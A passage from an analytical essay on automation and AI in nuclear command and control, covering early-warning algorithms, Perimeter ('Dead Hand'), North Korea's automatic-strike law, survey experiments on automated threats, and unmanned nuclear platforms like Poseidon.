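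Promises to keep humans in control do not address this risk. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* notes that AI could process warning data, and even suggest responses, without breaking that promise. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI used throughout the command system may give leaders false confidence in what they are told. China's 2025 white paper is vaguer than the 2024 statement. It calls for human control over "relevant weapons systems" without mentioning nuclear ones, as Saalman's 2026 survey points out.

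### Learning from attacks that never happened

Machine learning needs examples, and there has never been a nuclear missile attack to learn from. States test missiles and launch space rockets, so an algorithm can learn from real data what a rocket's exhaust looks like, but not which launches begin a nuclear war. Horowitz and colleagues write that there is "zero actual data" on reliable signs of an imminent pre-emptive attack. A learning system could at most detect that something unusual was happening, which would not distinguish an attack from the many other unusual events in a crisis.

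Simulated attacks can fill the gap, but they change the errors a system makes. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, describes this effect in software that searches satellite images for mobile missile launchers. Because there are many pictures of ordinary trucks and few of launchers, an algorithm trained for overall accuracy learns to label doubtful vehicles as trucks and misses launchers. Adding artificial pictures of launchers helps it find more of them, but also makes it mistake more trucks for launchers.

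The imbalance is far worse for nuclear attacks. An algorithm trained only on the historical record could achieve perfect accuracy by never reporting an attack. Engineers therefore have to train it on simulated attacks, and their expectations shape what it detects. A government that fears a disarming strike will probably simulate many subtle ones, and a system trained on those may find signs of attack in harmless events. VRYAN had a similar fault, although intelligence officers supplied its biased data.

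Chinese experts have raised some of the same concerns. *China Brief* cites one who thinks the shortage of good training data could make AI unreliable in nuclear systems. Others worry that an enemy could reveal or hide information to mislead a model, or fake recordings of leaders to deceive another country's intelligence service.

### Buying time and exposing false alarms

More automation could also make warning safer. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), from the British think tank Chatham House, suggests that AI could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis by recognising patterns faster than people can. According to *China Brief*, some Chinese experts likewise expect AI to screen incoming data and separate real warnings from false ones before commanders are overwhelmed.

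Automation may save only a modest amount of time. According to the reported Chinese figures, an alert reaches a command centre within about two and a half minutes of a satellite detecting the missile, so faster processing could save at most that much. That would still help a leader who has perhaps ten minutes to decide. But automation would not shorten the wait for a second sensor, because radar cannot detect the missile until it rises above the horizon. A government could use the time saved to wait for the radar if it is cautious, or to launch earlier if it is frightened.

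AI has more to offer in rejecting false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other systems could compare a suspicious heat signal with those of known launches, or detect that a sensor is behaving oddly. The latter seems especially promising, because equipment faults have caused several nuclear false alarms and engineers have plenty of real data on how equipment fails. Agahi cautions that software may recognise a launch correctly but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat.

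An insecure state has reason to distrust such a filter, because software that discards unlikely tracks will sometimes discard a real one, particularly if the enemy uses a new kind of missile or learns what the filter ignores. A government that mainly fears missing an attack may therefore set the filter so loosely that it removes few false alarms. Horowitz also expects people to trust a technology too little after early disappointments with it. Officers who distrust a good filter for this reason can fail to recognize a false alarm.

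Better warning can make a secure state more likely to launch by mistake. Suppose a filter cuts false alarms tenfold and misses no additional attacks. An alarm in a crisis is then 99 per cent likely to be real. The insecure state's chance of launching by mistake in a 30-day crisis falls from 3 per cent to 0.3 per cent. The secure state used to wait, but the alarm now exceeds its 95 per cent threshold for launching, so its chance of a mistaken launch rises from zero to 0.3 per cent. A leader can still decide to wait, but waiting becomes harder to justify as the warning becomes more believable.

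Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. If insecurity drives automation, we would expect this of a state with a strong second strike, such as the United States, but the Pentagon may simply have found easier uses for AI.

Sensors and software change how likely an alarm is to be real, but they don't change how confident a government must be before it launches. To raise that threshold, a government has to reduce what it would lose by waiting. Submarines that can still retaliate after the silos are destroyed do this, and Soviet officers said Perimeter was meant to do it too.

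## Automatic retaliation and delegated launch authority

A government that waits to see whether an alarm is real must still be able to retaliate if it is, but the first warheads may kill everyone authorized to order retaliation. States have prepared for this in three ways. Leaders can delegate launch authority to their commanders in advance. They can leave sealed orders for crews that lose contact with home. They can also build an automatic retaliation system, which launches, or passes on launch authority, if preset conditions are met and the leaders do not respond.

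### Commanders, letters and machines

The United States relied on predelegation. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) reported that American commanders had advance authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, and Blair presumed they were still in force in 1993. Schwartz and Horowitz write that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. An officer with this authority can weigh the evidence and decide not to fire, but may also fire wrongly.

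Britain uses sealed orders, known as letters of last resort. Each new prime minister writes by hand to the commanders of the four missile submarines, and each submarine carries its letter in a safe. Officers open it only if a series of checks convinces them that an attack has destroyed the British government. The letter can reportedly tell them to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use their own judgment, or to join an ally's forces. Officials destroy the letters unread when the prime minister leaves office.

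This secrecy lets a prime minister threaten retaliation without being committed to it, because an enemy must allow for the possibility that the letter orders full retaliation. The arrangement also depends on a submarine that can hide for weeks while its officers listen for a signal from home. The crew of a missile silo may have only minutes before the next warheads arrive, so a country without a secure submarine force would struggle to copy the British system.

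| | Predelegation | Sealed orders | Automatic retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses to retaliate | A commander, after the attack | The leader, in advance | The leader, by activating the system in advance |
| Evidence that the leaders are gone | Lost contact and signs of nuclear explosions | Long silence, which the crew investigates | Sensor readings and a dead communications link |
| Who can still refuse | The commander | The submarine's officers | Officers in a bunker, or nobody, depending on the design |
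| Main danger | An unauthorised or panicked launch | An order that does not fit the situation | A launch that no informed person would have chosen |

After a decapitation strike, the survivors may be unable or unwilling to send a launch order. Deterrence has already failed by then, and retaliation would kill millions of people without saving the survivors' own country. According to a Kirkus review of David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*, Soviet commanders feared that operators' consciences would stop them from launching, and tried to push through a design run by computers. Spare radios and command posts help only with sending the order, whereas a machine could also replace the person who might refuse.

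### How Perimeter was supposed to work

Perimeter, which many writers call Dead Hand, entered service in 1985, according to Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*. Published accounts differ on details, but most describe roughly this sequence:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest Soviet military body, activates the system. In Blair's account it sends a "fail deadly" message to a radio station near Moscow. The message contains part of the codes that normally prevent lower-ranking officers from launching missiles.
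2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, list radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors, while Beudot lists light sensors instead of radiation sensors.
3. If the sensors detect an explosion, the system checks whether it still has a link to the General Staff. HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a page on a radio hobbyists' wiki and so a weak source, adds that the system shuts down if the link works and 15 minutes to an hour pass without further signs of attack.
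4. If the link is dead, launch authority passes to the officers on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. The officers launch command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. During a flight of about 30 minutes, the rockets broadcast launch orders to the missile fields below.
6. The surviving missiles receive the orders and launch. Blair wrote that they needed no help from local crews, and that even missiles on trucks would fire themselves.

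The command rockets exist because an attacker would try to cut cables and destroy ground transmitters early in a war. A rocket high above the country can still send orders to launchers that have lost every other link.

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two long-range Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. Blair identified them as a test of the system. From a simulated war room in Leningrad, the General Staff activated the radio station, which sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to Kamchatka in the Soviet far east. The test is good evidence that a rocket could carry a launch order to a distant silo, but it is no evidence that sensors could start the process, since nobody had set off a nuclear explosion near Moscow.

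### How automatic it was

Blair concluded that Perimeter was almost fully automatic after interviewing Russians who had designed and operated it. US officials confirmed key details of their accounts. A small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" at the radio station, but electronic devices registered the lost link and the explosions, assembled a launch order with codes, and sent it to rockets that fired automatically.

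Less than a month before Blair's article appeared, the missile engineer Viktor Surikov gave a very different account to John Hines, an American researcher working under a Pentagon contract. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) summarizes the interview. Surikov said that he and his staff had designed a trigger that would launch the command rockets if seismic, light and radiation sensors detected an attack and the leaders were dead or out of contact. The director of his institute and the party official responsible for military industry approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin, and the trigger "was never realized". Yet Hines noted that Korobushin had told him months earlier that the system existed.

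Both accounts could be partly right. The Soviet Union may have put the command rockets into service but abandoned the trigger that would have fired them without anyone's consent. That would fit the 1984 test and Hoffman's story of commanders who pushed for a computer-run version. It would also fit ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, in which launch authority returns to officers in a bunker once the earlier conditions hold. But it would contradict Blair's claim that the electronics issued the order themselves.

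The evidence is thin on both sides. Hines wrote up Surikov's interview from notes, and Blair did not name his Russian sources. Much of the later reporting relies on Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who helped build Perimeter. The journalist Nicholas Thompson told ABC News that Yarynich feared his openness had put him at risk.

Even if officers had the final say, they may not have used any judgment. Hoffman told ABC News that people still argue about this, and some expect that soldiers trained to obey would have acted like parts of the machine. Suppose, for illustration, that during a crisis the sensors have a 1 in 1,000 chance of falsely reporting a nuclear explosion, and the link to the General Staff has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the two faults are independent, they coincide once in 100,000 crises, so the system looks very safe even without officers.

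A single real explosion in Moscow could cause both conditions at once. It might come from an accidental launch, or from a limited strike that surviving leaders would not want to answer with every remaining missile. A fully automatic system would launch everything, even with its sensors working perfectly. Officers in a bunker might wonder why only one warhead had landed, as Petrov wondered in 1983 why the United States would attack with only five missiles.

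### A reason to wait

Former Soviet officers said that Perimeter was meant to let leaders wait out an ambiguous warning. The earlier example of launch on warning can show how much patience it might buy. The insecure state in that example put the harm from a mistaken launch and the harm from failing to launch in time both at 20, so its threshold was 50 per cent. Suppose that a system like Perimeter would still deliver retaliation with probability *r*. The harm from waiting falls to 20(1 − *r*), and the threshold for launching becomes

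*p*\* = 20 / (20 + 20(1 − *r*)) = 1 / (2 − *r*).

The threshold rises from 50 to 67 per cent if *r* is 0.5, and to 95 per cent, the same as the secure state's, if *r* is 0.95. In that example, an alarm during the crisis was 91 per cent likely to be real, so the leaders would wait only if they believed the system would work more than nine times in ten.

A launch order achieves nothing if the attack has destroyed the missiles. If the order has a 95 per cent chance of getting through, but there is only a 70 per cent chance that enough missiles survive, *r* is about 0.67. The threshold is then 75 per cent, so the leaders would still launch on the alarm.

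Surikov's interview suggests that Soviet leaders had doubts of this kind. He told Hines that the truly knowledgeable ones did not believe their communications, launchers and missiles could survive an attack and respond effectively, so they preferred to strike first in a crisis and saw launching under attack as a much less attractive fallback. If he was right, Perimeter can't have reassured them much. He may have exaggerated, because he was defending Soviet policy and had just accused the United States of planning to strike first. His claim still counts against the explanation the officers gave after the Cold War, when that explanation made the system look responsible.

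The officers' account helps explain the secrecy. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine to deter an attack but fails to announce it in time, which defeats the purpose. A system intended to calm Soviet leaders would work even if only they knew about it. Publicity could have weakened it, because the United States might have looked for the radio station, prepared to jam the rockets, or tried to fake the General Staff's signal to make the system stand down.

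Secrecy also limited Perimeter's value as a deterrent, since an American planner who had never heard of it might have expected decapitation to work. When Thompson described the system to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

### North Korea's automatic strike

North Korea has been far more open. Its leader, Kim Jong Un, has reason to fear decapitation, because South Korea has publicly described plans for precision strikes on the North's missile launchers and leadership. In September 2022 North Korea adopted a law on nuclear policy which says that if an attack puts its command system in danger, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following an "operation plan decided in advance". The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* notes that this provision was new.

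Analysts disagree about what "automatically" means here. APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, a commentary by the South Korean defence researcher Lee Sangkyu, compares the provision to Perimeter. Lee thinks reading the provision as predelegation would be excessive, and expects North Korea to try to build a system like Perimeter in the long term. The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through* reports the analyst Ankit Panda's suggestion that a senior official might have authority to order strikes if Kim were dead.

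38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) gives a third reading of the plan, as an order that Kim prepares in advance. In a crisis he would give commanders a recorded or written instruction to fire the available weapons from chosen sites at chosen targets. The article notes that the law also creates a command organisation to assist Kim from decision to execution, which implies that people remain involved.

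The most likely meaning seems to be a standing order. "Automatically" need not imply a machine, since contracts can renew automatically without one, and the published wording mentions no sensors or computers. Engineers would also find it hard to turn a judgment like "in danger" into a measurement. Lee himself writes that North Korea's early warning is weak, which would make a reliable trigger difficult to build.

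The North Korean law sets a much broader condition for a strike than Perimeter's. The Soviet system reportedly required both nuclear explosions and a loss of communications with the leadership before anyone could launch. The North Korean law requires only an attack that endangers the command system, so it could apply to a conventional attack while Kim was still alive, and North Korea would then be the first to use nuclear weapons. The broad condition suits a government that mainly fears conventional missiles aimed at its leaders, but it removes the requirement for nuclear explosions, whose absence would help expose a false alarm.

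A standing order also suits Kim politically because it leaves the decision to him alone. 38 North's article points out that naming a successor could create a rival, and that giving generals launch authority would require trust he has rarely shown. He has replaced his senior commanders far more often than his father or grandfather did.

The same arrangement makes Kim a tempting target, because an enemy who kills him before he sends the order may prevent any retaliation. An order written in advance is useful only for a massive strike, because it cannot be adapted to what the enemy does next and provides no way to hold weapons back for bargaining or end the war. The article therefore predicted that Kim would have to reconsider the arrangement if he wanted to use nuclear weapons in limited ways on the battlefield.

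### The 2026 constitution and the headlines

North Korea revised its constitution in March 2026. South Korea's government released a text in May, and North Korea published its own in November, confirming the reported changes (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*). Article 89 gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, the top state body, which Kim heads. The chairman "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state's nuclear command organisation, according to the translation in *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (Institute for the Study of War, 2026).

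Many news reports misdescribed North Korea's revised constitution. Fox News' *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike*, citing The Telegraph, reported that the constitution now required a retaliatory nuclear strike if an assassin killed Kim, but Article 89 does not mention assassination or require a strike. The News International quoted the promise of an automatic strike from what it called the revised Article 3 of the nuclear policy law. North Korea may have amended that law again in 2026, but the quoted words are almost identical to the 2022 text, so the promise was already more than three years old.

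North Korea's 2022 provision cannot have been a response to the US and Israeli strikes that killed much of Iran's leadership earlier in 2026. Andrei Lankov, a historian in Seoul, told The News International that "Iran was the wake-up call". The strikes may have encouraged North Korea to write delegation into the constitution, although the assembly had been revising the document for several years.

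It is unclear whether Article 89 changed anything in practice. The Institute for the Study of War calls it North Korea's first public mention of nuclear delegation and suggests that Kim may want dispersed forces to keep working after they lose contact with the capital. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says Article 89 very probably disclosed plans that had existed for years. It traces those plans to the 2022 law, although 38 North's earlier article found nothing in that law about passing launch authority to a successor.

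North Korea has more reason to delegate launch authority than it did in 2022. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, estimates that it has 60 to 100 weapons, compared with Kristensen and Korda's estimate of 60, and describes realistic exercises for battlefield nuclear strikes on South Korean bases and ports. Short-range weapons spread among many units are hard for one man to control. But the constitution permits Kim to delegate without requiring it, much as Pakistan's 2007 ordinance permitted delegation, and no public evidence shows that Kim has done so.

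### Automation as a threat

A state can use automation both to ensure retaliation and to make an opponent back down, like a driver in the game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel. Schelling described a less absolute threat, in which one of two mountaineers roped together moves closer to the edge. A threat to jump is hard to believe because jumping would be suicidal, but the growing risk of a slip may persuade the other climber to give in. Delegating launch authority to officers works partly in this way, because it raises the chance that somebody will fire. Delegating it to a computer can go further, because fear of dying in the war that follows won't stop a computer from firing.

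Let *L* be what the target loses by backing down, *N* what it would lose in a nuclear strike, and *d* the amount by which defiance raises the chance of a strike. The target does better to back down when

*d* > *L*/*N*.

Suppose *L*/*N* is 0.4. If the target thinks a human leader is probably bluffing, *d* might be 0.2, and the target defies the threat. If a machine would almost certainly fire, *d* might be 0.9, and the target backs down. If the target is unsure about the machine and assigns a probability *b* that it exists and works as described, *d* is 0.9*b* + 0.2(1 − *b*), which passes 0.4 once *b* reaches about 29 per cent. The threat can therefore succeed even if the target thinks the machine is probably a bluff.

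That makes bluffing attractive, and a target that knows this will be harder to convince. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, note that a state is very unlikely to share its source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Even if it did, the target would also need to know that the real system was running the same code, that someone had switched it on, and that the leader had no hidden way to cancel a launch. A leader who wants to appear committed but still be able to back out has good reason to build a hidden override and deny that it exists.

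To convince an adversary that its retaliation is automatic, a state could demonstrate the system in a test, announce it publicly so that the leader's reputation is at stake, or tell the adversary privately. A test like the Soviet one in 1984 can show that the equipment works, but not that nobody can stop it. Schwartz and Horowitz think the claim would be easier to believe from a state that is losing a war, or from an autocrat who is known to distrust his generals. Intelligence agencies might also confirm the claim. Because outsiders can't see the software, these signs all concern the government's motives and behaviour.

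### The experiments in Britain

Schwartz and Horowitz's British experiments tested whether an automated threat would work if the target believed it. In their Estonian scenario, set in 2030, Vladimir Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain or elsewhere in Europe if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

In one version of the scenario, Putin would decide whether to launch, while in the other, Russian artificial intelligence would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence confirmed the threat in both versions. The first study stated that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The later two studies dropped that sentence because a real system might allow someone to override it.

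In the two public studies, each participant read one version. The members of parliament read both, in random order, which made better use of a small sample. The table shows how responses to the automated threat differed from responses to the human-controlled one.

| Respondents | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy it | Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use |
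|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower; 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9% | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | About 39% for both threats | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

Automation clearly made the threat more believable to the public, but its effect on behaviour was less consistent. In the first study, 42 to 47 per cent of respondents still supported defying Russia. The nine-point change among members of parliament was a net shift of about ten people. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that these politicians were less certain about what a computer would do and wanted to avoid the worst outcome, or that they thought an automated threat gave them a better excuse to back down.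 The experiments tested neither explanation.

The public's fear of accidents is harder to interpret. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that it may help the state making the threat, because the target will want to avoid a disaster. But backing down is worthwhile only if it makes a strike less likely. In the first study, automation added 12.3 points to the perceived chance of a strike if NATO intervened, and slightly more to the perceived chance of a mistaken strike if NATO stayed out. If respondents meant these figures literally, the difference between the two risks, *d*, hardly changed, and they had no better reason to back down than before. Those who became more cautious may simply have been reacting to a more frightening situation.

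The scenario also removed the largest obstacle to such a threat by having intelligence agencies confirm it. Real governments would probably be less sure, so the measured effects may be close to the most that automation could achieve. Political backlash against the threatening state, however, looked small. Compared with an explicit threat under human control, the automated one did not significantly increase public support for military spending or reduce support for nuclear disarmament. It did both when compared with a vague threat that did not mention nuclear weapons.

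### An American dead hand

In a 2019 article, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin suggested defending the United States with an artificial intelligence system that would make up for short warning times. With responses chosen in advance, the system would detect an attack, decide on the response and direct the nuclear forces itself. They feared that without it, an attacker could cripple American command before the president could act, or force the president into a hurried and dangerous choice.

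They called this a dead hand, but Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions and a broken communications link, whereas a system meant to overcome short warning times would have to act on the warning itself. It would therefore act on false alarms too. With the single sensor in the earlier example, it would have a 3 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake in a 30-day crisis. Waiting for a second sensor to agree would use up some of the time the system was supposed to save.

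The proposal found little support. Within weeks Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's artificial intelligence centre and strongly favoured military AI, said nuclear command and control was the one area where he hesitated. *Delegating Destruction* notes that nearly all scholars, including those relatively optimistic about AI in nuclear forces, see substantial risk in removing people from decisions about nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz add that a machine might act too fast for anyone to correct its mistakes. They would rather the United States and its allies strengthened their ability to retaliate.

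Lowther and McGiffin's concern about time applies less to American submarines at sea than to the president, who might be killed before sending them an order. Surviving command aircraft, a successor in another city or launch authority delegated in advance could each deal with that problem without requiring a computer to judge within minutes whether an attack was real.

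## Unmanned nuclear delivery platforms

An unmanned delivery platform is an aircraft, vessel or submarine that carries a nuclear weapon without a crew. Someone far away can still decide when to fire, whereas automatic retaliation takes people out of the launch decision. This difference narrows if the radio link fails, because the platform can then only follow instructions programmed beforehand.

### Platforms that return and vehicles that do not

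Horowitz and colleagues distinguish launch platforms from delivery vehicles. A platform, such as a bomber, missile truck or submarine, can launch a weapon or return without firing. A delivery vehicle is the bomb, missile or torpedo that carries the warhead to its target, and it is not expected to return. Delivery vehicles have long operated without crews, while platforms have had crews aboard. A state can keep a platform on patrol for years in peacetime, but it normally launches a delivery vehicle only after deciding to attack. A fault aboard an unmanned platform could therefore cause a crisis even when nobody intended to attack.

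Russia's Poseidon, also called Status-6, could serve as either a delivery vehicle or a platform. It is a nuclear-powered torpedo at least 20 metres long, with a warhead rumoured to be in the multi-megaton range. When a submarine fires it straight at a port, it is a delivery vehicle. But the Russian military expert Dmitry Boltenkov told the newspaper Izvestia that Poseidon could wait somewhere in the ocean and start its mission on a signal, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026). Horowitz and colleagues also mention reports of a launcher on the seabed. A Poseidon that waited at sea for months would serve as a platform, and an enemy that detected its launch could no longer infer that an attack had begun.

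It helps to ask separately whether a system can wait for orders and whether it can come back.

| System | Can wait for an order after leaving its base or carrier | Can return with its weapon | Crew aboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed bomber | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ballistic missile | No | No | No |
| Nuclear-armed drone bomber (proposed) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Poseidon, fired straight at a target | No | Unknown | No |
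| Poseidon, waiting at sea (described by a Russian expert) | Yes | Unknown | No |

### What an insecure state could gain

Crews of the American B-2 bomber have flown missions of up to 40 hours. Unmanned aircraft have already stayed up for 80 hours, and with refuelling in the air they could fly until they ran short of engine oil or something broke. Suppose each bomber needs 40 hours on the ground between flights. With 40-hour flights, half the fleet would be in the air at any time, out of reach of a surprise attack on its airfields. That share would rise to two-thirds with 80-hour flights and 86 per cent with ten-day flights. The tankers would still need airfields of their own.

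Bombers on the ground are vulnerable to attack. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones destroyed seven Russian Tu-95 bombers at two air bases, according to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). Russia has since dispersed its newer Tu-160s among several airfields, which did not require unmanned bombers.

Putin presented Poseidon in 2018 as an answer to American missile defences, whose interceptors are built to hit warheads in space and cannot stop a torpedo. Kristensen and colleagues describe a long-held Russian conviction that these defences are a real future risk to Russia's ability to retaliate, though they think prestige and weak conventional forces also drive Russian modernisation. Today's defences pose little apparent threat to that ability. By the earlier calculation, 44 American interceptors could cover about 11 warheads, and Russia has about 1,600 on its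 deployed ballistic missiles. Poseidon therefore addresses a vulnerability that Russian leaders expect in the future, and they may reasonably worry about what the United States will build in 20 years.

Unmanned platforms could also reduce the number of people able to disobey. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a government afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them. A force of drones flown from one bunker would serve that purpose. Poseidon is less suitable because it currently travels aboard a submarine with a crew of about 110.

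### With nobody aboard

A bomber crew can notice that an order makes no sense, question it, or turn back. Horowitz and colleagues write that leaders who send an unmanned platform on patrol have in effect delegated the decision to start a nuclear war to some combination of the communications link and the onboard software.

The hardest thing to program is what an unmanned aircraft should do when it loses its communications link. If it flies home, an enemy can send every nuclear bomber home by jamming their radios, which is what an insecure state fears. If it attacks, each aircraft is in effect an automatic retaliation system, and a broken antenna could start a war. If it circles and waits, it only postpones the choice until the fuel runs low. A crew faces the same problem, but can look for explosions on the horizon, try another radio or listen to a civilian station.

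Hacking presents a similar dilemma. An intruder might take control of the aircraft through its communications link, and no one aboard could disconnect it. Cutting the link would prevent this, but the aircraft could then no longer be recalled. Even without the link, malware could get in through the maintenance software that technicians use on the ground. In the worst case, a third party could cause catalytic escalation by using one state's drone to attack another. Horowitz and colleagues consider this less likely than losing control.

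An enemy might also recover a nuclear-armed drone that crashed. In 2011 an American RQ-170 stealth drone crashed in Iran, leaving sensitive technology in Iranian hands. A nuclear-armed drone could have left a warhead there. Russia has lost a nuclear-powered weapon at sea, in one of nearly a dozen failed tests of its Burevestnik cruise missile. Kristensen and colleagues report that the attempt to recover it killed five scientists and two soldiers.

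Flying nuclear weapons on patrol risks accidents even with a crew aboard. The United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air for much of the 1960s and stopped in 1968, after crashes in Spain and Greenland had scattered radioactive material. Longer unmanned patrols would leave more time for something to go wrong.

### A torpedo still on its way

Poseidon's reported top speed of 70 knots is very fast for a torpedo but very slow for a nuclear weapon. Horowitz and colleagues calculate that it would need about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, and about 10.5 hours from near Bermuda. These times are somewhat too long because their distances appear to be in ordinary miles, while a knot is one nautical mile an hour, and a nautical mile is 15 per cent longer. The error makes little difference, since their times fit a speed of 61 knots and the Russian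 estimates reported by 凤凰网 range from 60 to 70. The table converts the distances to nautical miles and adds an invented speed of 20 knots, in case the torpedo has to travel quietly.

| Launch point, with New York as the target | Nautical miles | At 70 knots | At 60 knots | At 20 knots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near Bermuda | 650 | 9 hours | 11 hours | 33 hours |
| Denmark Strait | 2,520 | 36 hours | 42 hours | 5 days |
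| Bear Island, at the edge of the Barents Sea | 3,480 | 50 hours | 58 hours | 7 days |

Poseidon travels 35 nautical miles in the 30 minutes that a missile takes to fly between Russia and the United States. If Russia fired one of these torpedoes from the Denmark Strait and the two governments agreed to stop fighting 24 hours later, it would still be 840 nautical miles from New York. It would take another 12 hours to arrive and carry out a nuclear attack that neither government still wanted.

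Russia could try to recall a Poseidon torpedo launched before a ceasefire, if its designers allowed for that. Radio waves travel badly through seawater, so the order might not arrive. If each recall had an independent 90 per cent chance of working, the chance of stopping all six torpedoes from one submarine would be 53 per cent. Russia could instead tell the United States where to look, but Boltenkov thinks only certain torpedoes could catch Poseidon, and then only with great luck. American leaders would also have to believe that Russia had launched the weapon before the ceasefire.

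A slow weapon could in principle be easier to stop than a missile. Engineers could give Poseidon the fail-safe rule that American bombers once followed, so that it would abort unless it received an order to continue. But an enemy could then stop it by killing the Russian leadership after launch, and Russia wants the weapon for a war in which that might happen. If Poseidon instead continued unless recalled, it could still strike after the leadership was killed, but it might also strike after a ceasefire. This is the always/never dilemma again, and a state that doubts its second strike has reason to let the weapon continue by default, even though that is more dangerous.

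### What Russia has tested

Kristensen and colleagues date Poseidon's first underwater trials to December 2018. The Belgorod, a converted submarine that can reportedly carry six of the torpedoes, joined the navy in July 2022. Russia apparently aborted a test that November. A mock-up was reportedly ejected in January 2023, and another test may have followed in June.

In October 2025 Putin announced that a submarine had launched a Poseidon and that its reactor had run for a certain time. *Signal and Substance*, an assessment by the private intelligence firm Grey Dynamics, notes that Russia released no telemetry, images or location, and that no independent sensor is publicly known to have confirmed the test. Even if Putin's account is accurate, the test showed that the reactor could start after launch, which falls far short of showing that Poseidon could cross an ocean. Kristensen and colleagues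 did not believe the weapon was operational as of March 2026. On 26 July Putin said that the work was in its final stage and moving towards combat duty (Петров 2026, *Беспилотный подводный аппарат "Посейдон" вскоре поставят на боевое дежурство*).

The carrier submarines are easier to follow because outsiders can watch a shipyard. The Khabarovsk, the first submarine built from the start to carry Poseidon, was due to enter service in 2020 but left its construction hall only in November 2025. It first put to sea on 17 August 2026, according to Russian military blogs cited in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026). Neither the shipyard nor state media had announced the voyage. A second boat, the Orenburg, is under construction, and Nilsen found no information on whether work on a third has begun.

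Official plans put delivery of the torpedo itself in 2027, and the experts in Izvestia expect the first ones on duty before 2030. Grey Dynamics thinks the torpedo is unlikely to be operational within five years, though it is less confident in this than in its other judgments. The later dates look more believable given how late the Khabarovsk is.

Russia's priorities also make it harder to explain Poseidon by insecurity alone. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the share of modern weapons in Russia's nuclear triad of land missiles, submarines and bombers fell from 95 to 92 per cent in 2025, while Putin showed far more interest in systems such as Poseidon and Burevestnik. A government concerned only with its ability to retaliate would probably put its ordinary missiles first.

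### North Korea's Haeil

North Korean state media announced the Haeil, or "tsunami", in March 2023 as an underwater drone for nuclear attacks on ports and naval groups. In April they said a version called Haeil-2 had travelled a simulated 1,000 kilometres in about 71 hours. If those figures are right, it averaged about 14 kilometres an hour, roughly a ninth of Poseidon's reported top speed. South Korea's military said in 2023 that the North had probably exaggerated its claims. North Korean state media reported a test of another version in January 2024. Photographs suggest that North Korea has built and tested some kind of underwater vehicle, but they cannot establish its range or show that it carries a working nuclear warhead.

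More recent announcements concern weapons other than the Haeil, so they are not evidence that it is in service. In October 2026 North Korean state media reported a test of the Zam-2.0, a torpedo said to use artificial intelligence, but released no images (Sokolin, 2026, *North Korea tests new high-precision AI-equipped torpedo*). The next month North Korea said it would deploy a new type of torpedo in early 2027 (The Korea Herald, 2026, *N. Korea tests new torpedo, eyes early 2027 deployment*).

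North Korea's Haeil appears to be a one-trip delivery vehicle. State media said that crews could launch it from any coast or port, which would suit a state whose submarines are few and easy to watch. However, the North may be getting the usual alternative, its first nuclear-powered submarine. Newdick (2026) reports in *North Korea’s First Nuclear Submarine In Final Stage Of Construction* that South Korean military intelligence judges the vessel to be in the final stage of external construction. The state of its reactor is unknown.

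### Why the US Air Force wants crews

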